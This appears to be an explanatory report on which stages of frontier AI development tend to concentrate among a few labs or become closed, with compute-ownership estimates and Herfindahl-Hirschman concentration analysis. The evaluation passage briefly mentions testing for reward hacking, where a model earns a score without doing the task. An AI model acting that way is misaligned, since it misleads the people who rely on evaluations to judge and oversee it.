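# Which stages of frontier AI research are susceptible to centralization and closed-sourcing

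## The stages of frontier AI research

Frontier AI research is building AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The organizations that do it, called frontier labs, go through much the same stages in sequence. They acquire chips, gather data, run experiments, choose a training recipe, train the model, train it further on particular skills, test it and decide how to release it. Each stage has its own inputs, output and set of organizations able to carry it out.

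A stage of research centralizes when only a few organizations can carry it out at the frontier. It becomes closed-sourced, or closes, when the organizations that carry it out do not disclose its inputs, methods or results. Either can happen without the other, though public argument tends to treat them as a single trend towards a few secretive companies.

### One model through the chain

Frontier labs publish too little for an outsider to trace how one of their models was made. The K2-Horizon family is easier to trace because the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, released the family's six models in November 2026 with nearly everything that went into them. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes each step. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It performs about as well as other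 downloadable models on coding and office tasks but worse on expert-level science. This puts it somewhat behind the frontier, but its builders went through the same stages as a frontier lab does.

The first stage is acquiring computing power, or compute, which takes money, electricity and processors. The K2 Team used Nvidia H200 chips, eight to a server, on a network fast enough for the chips to exchange results throughout a training run. Many model builders rent such machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, estimates that five US companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute.

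Pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The data stage supplies the text by turning raw web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers into a cleaned and weighted corpus. The 375-billion-parameter model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. To supplement the text it collected, the team used language models to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Labs do this work in-house, and so do some non-profits. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens alongside its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

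Because pretraining takes most of the compute in a model's development, researchers settle the important choices beforehand, in experiments on models small enough to train many times. The K2 Team, for instance, first planned to train its flagship on about 67 million tokens per update, close to the figure the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for V3. It tested scaled-down versions of that batch size on narrow models, then tried half as much. Halving the batch size reduced final training loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text held out from training, the improvement was much smaller, and one of the three model widths did slightly worse, but the team still halved the flagship's batch size. This stage produces knowledge of that sort, which is expensive to obtain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 to experiments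 rather than final training runs.

The training recipe combines those findings into a full set of choices about architecture, data mixture, settings and the order of phases. It includes some rules that carry over from small models to large ones. In the K2 Team's tests, the best learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment to the model, fell with the inverse square root of the parameter count, so a model 100 times larger would need a rate a tenth as high. A lab that has chips, a corpus and a recipe can train a model quickly. Ai2 worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to one of 32 billion. The process took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research behind the recipe, and the model is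 small by frontier standards. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars.

A pretrained model does little more than continue a text, and post-training makes it useful. Post-training uses demonstrations of good work and reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks in which the model acts and receives a score. The K2 Team trained five copies of its flagship model, each in one domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. The copies worked in a sandboxed computer, with a search engine or with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcomes, and training strengthened the behaviour that succeeded. The team then merged the five sets of parameters into one, which took minutes, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Post-training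 took 13.3 days in total. Groups that have never pretrained a model can start at this stage by downloading someone else's.

Evaluation continues throughout development. Developers test saved copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and use the scores to guide the next round of work. Tests showed that the merged K2 model had trouble with unfamiliar agent software (the programs that let a model use tools), so the team aimed its last round of training at that problem. The team also checked the model for safety and for reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the task. Outside firms such as Artificial Analysis test the finished product.

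The last stage is release, when the developer decides who may use the model and how. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of options from internal use only, through hosted access and access by application programming interface (API), to free download of weights, data and code. The weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The K2 Team chose the open end of this range, releasing 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. Nobody can take back such a release, because users keep their copies.

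### Centralization and closure

OpenAI's GPT-4 is a familiar example of both centralization and closed-sourcing. Few companies could have trained such a model in 2023, and OpenAI withheld details of its architecture, hardware, compute, training data and training method from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

A stage can be expensive and still be open. Very few organizations could have trained Kimi K3, but anyone can now download it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in July 2026, along with a technical report and parts of the infrastructure behind it, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

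A stage can also be closed without being centralized. Many companies can assemble a corpus good enough for a mid-sized model, but most don't release it, so a shortage of capable organizations cannot explain why this data is closed. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with models of similar size from Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, Meta and Mistral, all of which were released with their final weights but without their training data.

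Work on small models is widespread and public. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model of about two billion parameters that a small lab trained on RTX 5090 gaming cards for at most $5,090. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues at the University of Waterloo (*Project Greenhouse*, 2026) built a model that reorders search results. They started from public datasets, used a handful of chips for most of the experiments, and released the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

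Centralization and closed-sourcing call for different remedies. A disclosure rule does not help a university that cannot afford the chips, and if a public computing centre provided them, the university would still lack any recipe that a company withheld.

Developers also differ in how much they disclose, and the usual terms obscure these differences. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, acknowledges that "open source", applied to AI models, mainly means open weights. People can download an open-weight model, whatever its maker reveals about the data and recipe. A fully open model comes with weights, data, code and recipe. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a model family from Swiss public institutions, adds a fifth item, the values that the developers trained the model to follow. It also notes that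 even the strongest open releases typically include only the weights.

### From publishing to withholding

For decades AI researchers, including those in companies, published their work. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that Google and Facebook gave away their programming frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and that Google engineers openly described the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1.

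The move toward closed models began with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the model, citing the danger that it could be used to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and kept the dataset and part of the code private. Independent researchers soon built their own version, OpenGPT2, from OpenAI's technical reports alone, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). In 2020, OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3 but kept the weights closed.

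By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had also stopped publishing its methods. Its report cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily about keeping rivals from quickly replicating the work, and that safety would become important later, as models grew more capable. A company worried about competition has reason to withhold its methods even when the model itself is harmless. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) finds that the documentation for OpenAI's later models is scattered across system cards (summaries of a model's tests and risks), launch posts and product pages.

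Companies have opened and closed access to model weights several times since 2019, while the leading American labs have mostly disclosed less over time about their data and methods. In 2022 a consortium of more than 1,000 researchers released BLOOM, a fully open model comparable to GPT-3. Meta made its Llama models downloadable from 2023. Mistral, a French company that started as an open lab, kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024, while Alibaba and DeepSeek in China kept publishing weights. OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, though it described their training data only as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". In April 2026 Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

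### The organizations in late 2026

Epoch AI (2026) judges that five US developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Its estimates for December 2025 cover all the compute the labs use for research, training and serving customers.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Source of the chips |
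|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents nearly all from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents nearly all from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mainly Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mainly its parent SpaceX, which also rents capacity to rivals |

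The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have led.

The leading open-weight labs are Chinese: Moonshot, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) with GLM, and DeepSeek. They compete with less money. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's overall index in July, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). That ranking somewhat overstates how close it is to the closed models, since The Decoder reports that it trails well behind in mathematics and cyber tasks. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind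 the closed ones. The policy of publishing weights is not secure either. Analysts who spoke to Shen (2026) for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* warned that Beijing may change its rules as these models approach the frontier.

Non-profits and universities build most of the fully open models. Besides Ai2 and the Institute of Foundation Models, they include the Swiss institutions behind Apertus and the Marin project at Stanford. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size with about a sixth of the training tokens. But these groups have far less compute than OpenAI, which devoted roughly half its compute to research and training in 2025. At the end of the year, that half would have been about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or about 850 times the cluster on which Ai2 trained Olmo 3.

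### Why each stage needs its own answer

Talent, compute and data enter frontier AI research at different stages and have different owners, but warnings about the frontier usually treat it as one thing. On 30 June 2026, researchers and executives met in San Francisco for Open Frontier, a one-day event convened by Konwinski's Laude Institute. Heath (2026) writes in *The AI frontier is closing* that they talked about too much talent, compute and data pooling in a few closed labs. Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons in response, but a commons that solved one shortage could leave the others as they were.

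Lin and colleagues define full openness over the whole chain of steps that produces a model. They represent training as a network whose points are artefacts (a corpus, a set of weights) and whose arrows are computations that turn some artefacts into others. A model is fully open only if every artefact and every computation upstream of it is public. A model that starts from Qwen's weights does not qualify, however carefully its makers document their own additions, because some of the steps behind those weights are undisclosed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing has to stop somewhere, so they accept well-known public datasets as starting points without asking how every page in them was created.

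Openness at one stage therefore does not make the other stages open. Anyone can read the K2 Team's recipe and download its pretraining data, but repeating the pretraining run takes a lot of compute. The flagship model uses about 23.6 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the figure for Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model. At the efficiency Ai2 achieved, repeating the run would take 1,024 H100s about 80 days, not counting any experiments a group wanted to run of its own.

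Control of a single stage can shut outsiders out of frontier research. Chips are the clearest example because every later stage uses them. How much this matters depends on whether outsiders can work around it. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute, which would make up for some of the chips the company lacks. The Decoder raises the possibility that Moonshot relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, Moonshot used access to a rival's finished model in place of data and methods that the rival had never published.

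## How to judge whether a stage will concentrate or close

Outsiders can work around some shortages more easily than others. A lab that lacks chips has to buy or rent them from an owner with chips to spare. A lab that lacks a method can start using it as soon as it learns what the method is. Five questions bring out such differences between stages:

1. What does it cost to take part at the frontier?
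2. Does one user tie up the input, as with a chip, or can many users copy it, as with a method?
3. Can the holder use the input without revealing it?
4. How long is the replication lag, the time between one organization's result and outsiders' matching it?
5. Does a lead in the stage produce more of the same input?

The answers lead to two separate verdicts on each stage, one for centralization and one for closure.

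### Copying, secrecy and lag

Chips are what economists call a rivalrous input, because a chip that is training one lab's model cannot train another's at the same time. When chips are scarce, someone goes without, even if the owners are willing to share. Methods, datasets and finished weights are non-rivalrous, since copying them takes nothing away from the original. For this reason, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, consider zero the efficient price for a pretrained model. But the ease of copying also gives an owner a reason to keep a method secret, because a rival who learns it can use it indefinitely. Researchers don't fit neatly into either category, because each works for one employer at a time but takes knowledge along to the next.

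Some inputs, such as a chatbot's interface, are visible to anyone who uses the product. Training methods and weights are easier to hide, because customers see only the model's answers. A company can even sell further training of its model without handing over the weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes this arrangement. A maker of legal software, for example, cleans its own data and uploads it to the model provider's machines. The provider trains the model on that data, hosts the result, and charges one fee for the training and another for each use. Concealment is seldom complete, though, because a rival can still distil the model by training its own on the answers.

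The lag determines how long an advantage lasts. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 did not keep rivals behind for long. Korinek and Vipra report that within 20 months of the model's release, 16 labs had models that scored higher than the original version on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. One of them, xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. These labs may have caught up without discovering OpenAI's methods, by finding others that worked as well.

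How much a lag matters depends on how long the result stays useful. If a training method stays useful for three years, outsiders who need six months to match it lose at most a sixth of its value. If better methods replace it after four months, the same outsiders match it only after it is obsolete.

### Economies of scale and scope

Korinek and Vipra explain why high costs could leave only a few labs at the frontier. A developer pays a large fixed cost to pretrain a model and a smaller one to adapt it to each area of use. After that, each answer is cheap. The fixed costs are the same for a thousand users as for a billion, so a lab with more users pays less per user (an economy of scale). One model can also plan a holiday, check code and give health advice, so the lab can spread the cost of pretraining over all these uses (an economy of scope).

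Fixed costs limit how many labs a market can support. To use invented figures, suppose that customer revenue leaves the labs a combined $60 billion a year for development after running costs, and that staying at the frontier costs each lab $10 billion a year. The market can then support six labs. If the cost per lab triples while the available money doubles, it can support four. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. At that rate, it would grow about 30-fold in three years. They do not conclude that the number of labs must fall, because the market is also growing and they consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

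In Korinek and Vipra's account, compute is the largest of the three main inputs, and data and talent add to its effect. Companies that run search engines, email services or social networks hold data that others cannot collect, although a lab can replace some of it with synthetic data, which takes compute to make. Researchers want to work with one another and where there are enough chips for cutting-edge models, so a new lab often has to pay a premium to hire from the leading labs. Training more researchers takes years, and universities are losing the people who would teach them. The share of AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. A company that controls one of these inputs can also refuse to supply its rivals, so Korinek and Vipra count mergers and exclusive deals between labs and their suppliers as a further risk.

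A lead may also reinforce itself. More users generate more training data, which can improve the model and attract more users, although Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data is the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that this loop can favour firms that are behind if each additional batch of data is worth sufficiently less than the last. A lab can also use its best model to help build the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leading lab keeps pulling ahead and may end up with a monopoly.

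The digital platforms of the early 2000s are a precedent for concentration. Many companies lost money for years, until one or a few survivors took over and earned monopoly profits. Economists say that such a market has tipped. An important difference with AI models is that someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when another person signs up, whereas a social network becomes more useful when a person's friends join.

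The evidence for the theory is mixed so far. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), its first version, appeared when GPT-4 had a clear lead, and predicted that the market for the most advanced models would be highly concentrated. Fourteen months later, the revised version described fierce competition. On the leaderboard's ratings, the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one in a given comparison, and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Fierce competition in the early years is weak evidence either way, because platform markets also went through years of costly rivalry before they tipped.

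### The two verdicts

Each verdict is low, medium or high.

| Verdict | Centralization | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Ten or more comparable organizations can do the work at the frontier | Most of them disclose it, or cannot use it without revealing it |
| Medium | Six to nine can | They disclose part of it, or outsiders can work out the rest while it is still useful |
| High | Five or fewer can | They withhold it, and outsiders cannot work it out in time |

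The starting point for judging centralization is the number of organizations that do the work today. A stage is more likely to centralize if the cost of entry is rising, if only one user can have a key input at a time, if replication takes a long time, or if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. An input that can be copied makes centralization less likely, but only if somebody publishes it or outsiders can rediscover it with few resources.

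A judgment about closure starts with what organizations disclose today and depends most on whether they can use the input in secret. If they can't, the stage rates low for closure, even if they would prefer secrecy. If they can, they gain most from secrecy when the input is easy to copy, rivals would take a long time to find it themselves, and a lead makes further progress easier, because publishing would then give away a lasting advantage. Secrecy gains a company very little when rivals are likely to find the same thing within weeks.

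The K2 Team's test of batch sizes shows that centralization and susceptibility to closure can differ. Centralization is low because the test needed only scaled-down models, so many organizations could have run it, and anyone can use the result now that it is public. Susceptibility to closure is medium. A company with the same finding could have kept it secret, since users of the finished model cannot tell from its answers how many tokens went into each update, but outsiders could have repeated the test.

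Concentration and closure can also affect each other. Korinek and Vipra attribute the labs' move away from open publication to competition, so more competitors can mean less openness, at least when they sell similar products. Secrecy then makes it harder for newcomers to catch up, which may eventually reduce the number of competitors.

### Measuring concentration

A plain count of organizations is misleading when one of them does most of the work. Competition authorities therefore generally use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which gives large participants more weight:

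HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one participant's share of the total, written as a fraction. If the shares are in percent, the HHI is the sum of their squares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Their squares are 900, 900, 400 and 400, so the HHI is 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with a great many small firms scores close to zero.

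The HHI is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. It equals 10,000 divided by the HHI. For the four firms in the example, it is 3.8. If their shares were instead 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the HHI would be 7,300 and the effective number would fall to 1.4.

The boundaries between low, medium and high centralization follow American merger policy. *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines sets the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800, so a market of five equal firms exceeds it with a score of 2,000, while one of six falls below it at 1,667. Moderate concentration begins at 1,000, the score of ten equal firms. These thresholds are conventions, and the authorities raised the upper one to 2,500 in 2010 before returning it to 1,800 in 2023.

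### Three indices for the model market

The economist Piyush Akimitsu measures concentration throughout the AI supply chain and, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives three figures for the models, each in a different band.

| What the index covers | HHI | Effective number | Centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider, 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 | Medium |
| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | About 490 | About 20 | Low |
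| Frontier models, by developer's country, 2026 to July | About 5,539 | 1.8 | High |

Each figure is calculated correctly, but the shares are of different things. The country figure must be higher than a developer figure drawn from the same models, because combining two participants with shares of a% and b% adds 2ab to the index. Counting all Chinese developers as one participant and all American developers as another adds such a term for every pair of developers within each country.

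The 2026 country figure, which Akimitsu calls provisional, covers only 23 models, so a single release changes a country's share by more than four percentage points. The conclusion is the same for 2025, the last complete year, when Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organizations released 68. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 4,040, equivalent to at most 2.5 countries with equal shares.

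The country index is useful for judging the risk that a government might cut off access to models. The developer index is closer to a count of the organizations that can build one. But it gives every model equal weight, whether it leads the field or barely qualifies, and a lab that releases often gets a larger share. The sample also defines the frontier broadly, with 164 models in a single year. If it included only the strongest few, the developer index would probably be much higher.

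Companies under scrutiny have an interest in how broadly their market is defined. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, cites Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, who told Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1% of the $25 trillion global retail market. In a market defined that broadly, Amazon adds less than one point to the HHI.

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, so it leaves out people who use a lab's own chatbot and businesses that buy directly from a lab. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their use more widely than others do. The largest provider had 19% of the activity there in July 2026. The HHI of 1,149 is a lower bound because it omits the squared shares of small providers that OpenRouter reports only as a combined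 total. If that total were 10% and belonged to one company, the HHI would be 100 points higher.

Market share can look very different depending on whether it is measured by usage or revenue. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, but China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to the Epoch AI figures cited earlier. If those eight companies were the whole market, the Chinese share of revenue would be about 9%. Price probably explains part of the gap, since open-weight models can often process a lot of text for little money.

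Korinek and Vipra reproduce a fuller set of shares for the end of 2023, based on spending on generative AI. OpenAI had 39%, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. These three alone give an HHI of 2,470, equivalent to about four equal firms. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so at the model-building stage the two count as one supplier with 69%. That raises the HHI to 4,810, or 2.1 equal firms. The figures are too old to describe the market in 2026, since they still include Anthropic among the smaller providers. Revenue also leaves out free models such as Meta's Llama, so it is a better guide to which labs can pay for their next model than to which models people use.

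### Concentration and market power

A high HHI does not prove that a company has market power, the ability to charge more than competition would allow. Akimitsu cites Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton (2019), who reject inferring market power directly from concentration. Akimitsu also cites Shapiro's *Protecting Competition in the American Economy* (2019), which argues that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. Finding out why it rose requires studying the particular market. Even real market power need not harm consumers, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out.

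Price statistics are not enough to judge whether a stage will concentrate either. A correlation between prices and concentration does not show that one causes the other, because both result from underlying conditions such as demand and supply (Miller, Berry and colleagues, 2022, *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI in merger review*). For example, if a lab finds a much cheaper way to train models and cuts its prices, it gains customers, and concentration rises as prices fall.

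These economists still think concentration matters. Miller and colleagues, including Shapiro, consider economic theory consistent with the legal presumption that a merger is likely to do harm if it further concentrates an already concentrated market. The merging companies can try to rebut that presumption. Shapiro also favours stricter merger control.

Trends over time are even harder to interpret because they depend on how researchers define the market. Akimitsu cites one study that found concentration in the United States rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014, and another that found the median HHI of narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019. Baker and Scott Morton, in *Confronting Rising Market Power*, believe that market power has grown, but they don't base that conclusion on concentration trends. Others suspect that the experts have become too cautious.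 The Sling, a competition policy site, objects that the method in a recent paper by Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu could never show rising concentration. It adds that a low HHI doesn't prove there is competition, because companies in an unconcentrated market can reach monopoly outcomes by using the same pricing algorithm.

The warnings are more about prices than about who can do frontier research. In 2024, the leading labs were selling their models at close to cost, but a university still could not afford to train a competing one. Who can do the research depends most on whether outsiders have any substitute for the input. Akimitsu argues that a high HHI indicates a real bottleneck when an input has no ready substitute. Cloud computing scores 1,410 on the index, while the machines that print the most advanced chips come from one company and score 10,000.

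The damage a bottleneck can do also depends on the input's share of total cost. A small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage multiplied by the input's share. If an input makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, a 10% price rise makes the chip only 0.1% more expensive. But if the supplier refuses to sell, nobody can make the chip. Frontier labs are vulnerable to both higher compute prices and a refusal to supply compute, because it is their largest input cost and they cannot train a model without it.

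## Chips and data centres

Some companies make the hardware for frontier AI, others own the finished chips, and the labs use them, usually by renting. How concentrated one of these stages is doesn't determine how concentrated the others are, though people often quote a figure for one as if it described another. Nvidia could dominate chip sales while supplying a hundred labs, and even with a dozen chipmakers, two labs could be the only buyers.

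### Who makes the hardware

Making an AI accelerator, a chip used to train and run large models, takes several specialized steps. Engineers lay out its circuits with design software. A factory prints the finest circuits onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. Akimitsu gives an HHI for each of these steps, based on 2025 market figures, and one for the cloud companies that rent out finished machines.

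| Step | Leading suppliers | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms with 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | Three firms with 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron with 100% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC with 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | ASML with 100% | About 10,000 | 1.0 |

Only cloud infrastructure falls below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The cloud index uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity, so it only roughly indicates who controls AI chips. The packaging index is TSMC's share squared and omits competitors, which would add at most 100 points if a single rival held the other 10%.

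Akimitsu gives no HHI for the accelerators themselves but reports that Nvidia supplies about 86% of them, a share that alone would give an HHI of about 7,400. Nvidia's lead is smaller when measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the roughly 20 million sold by all the major makers. Epoch AI's total includes the chips Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres. Such chips give a few very large companies an alternative to Nvidia, but the chips still need memory and packaging from the same few suppliers.

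Monopolies like those of ASML and TSMC limit the supply of chips for everyone, but they don't determine which labs reach the frontier, because neither company sells to labs. When a step such as packaging cannot keep up with demand, the chips go to the buyers who ordered early and can pay the most. Concentrated production also lets governments cut off supply. Factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced processors. China, which produces 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in chips, banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that competition authorities can do little about such bottlenecks, because reviewing mergers cannot create a second lithography company.

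### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 25%, most of it in its own TPU chips, and Meta had roughly 10%. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together had about 36%, and none of them had more than Google. The five companies' shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of between about 1,160 and 1,470, depending on how those three divide the 36%. Smaller owners would add little to the index. Ownership is therefore moderately concentrated, equivalent to seven to nine equal owners.

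These estimates start from chip sales. Epoch AI allocates the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It compares different chips by their rated speed on 8-bit arithmetic, which doesn't always match their performance in practice. It attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear.

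Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, and their share has been falling. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, far short of the millions needed to close the gap. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

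Chip owners choose how to divide their supply. Google splits its chips among its own lab, products such as search and advertising, and outside customers, including Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google DeepMind. The company best able to rent chips to a new lab may also be its rival. The largest renters want to depend less on the companies that supply their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

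### Who uses them

The five US labs with the most compute use less of the world's supply than their prominence suggests. OpenAI's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025 depends on how many of the chips sold by then were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one or two quarters for installation, which leaves 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 10% to 15% of that total.

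The median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger world total and 51% of the smaller one. But if installation takes longer, Google and Meta also have fewer working chips than the median estimates. Epoch AI is therefore probably right that the five together used less than half. Much of the rest likely runs open-weight models, smaller labs' models, image and video generators, and social media recommendation systems.

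Epoch AI estimates each lab's compute from indirect evidence of varying quality. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its computing capacity over time, which it gave as electrical power, reaching 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's data centres filled up with the mix of chips Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, and divides the power among those chips. It repeats the calculation many times, varying uncertain assumptions such as whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling. Within the middle 90% of the results, the highest figure is about 1.75 times the lowest. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill comes to 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first method's median.

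The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had an interest in how investors saw its competitor, and the spending figures don't fit the memo very well, since Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a late burst of growth could explain the difference.

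Google DeepMind is harder still. Epoch AI multiplies the chips Google owns by the fraction in operation and by DeepMind's share of those:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100-equivalents

The last factor is largely guesswork and plausibly ranges from 0.32 to 0.67. As a result, the top of DeepMind's 90% range is 2.5 times the bottom. The ratio is 2.7 for Meta, because Epoch AI does not know how many of Meta's chips are used to recommend posts and advertisements. It is only 1.3 for SpaceXAI, most of whose chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis.

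Even with ranges this wide, these labs clearly have more compute than most others. All Chinese companies together owned about as much compute as Anthropic alone used. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. With five labs at this scale, the stage only just rates high for centralization. Epoch AI knows little about the internal labs at Microsoft and Amazon, and if one or both have comparable resources, the count rises to six or seven.

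The leaders' share is also growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them and keep growing a third faster than the total. They reach 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. To get there, they would have to outbid nearly everyone else, and once they had most of the supply, they could grow only as fast as the industry made chips.

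### What a newcomer faces

In 2025, long rental contracts were available at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. At those prices, a new lab would have paid $11 billion to $14 billion a year to rent a million H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Anthropic used at the end of that year. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. If long-contract prices rose by the same percentage, the lab would pay $15 billion to $18 billion a year. A public computing programme would have to pay similar prices.

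Even if a newcomer has the money, others may have already reserved the chips. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on contracts that last several years. Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, runs until the end of 2031. Two other customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. Such contracts increase the supply, because a cloud company with years of guaranteed rent can borrow to build more. But the new capacity goes first to the customers who signed for it.

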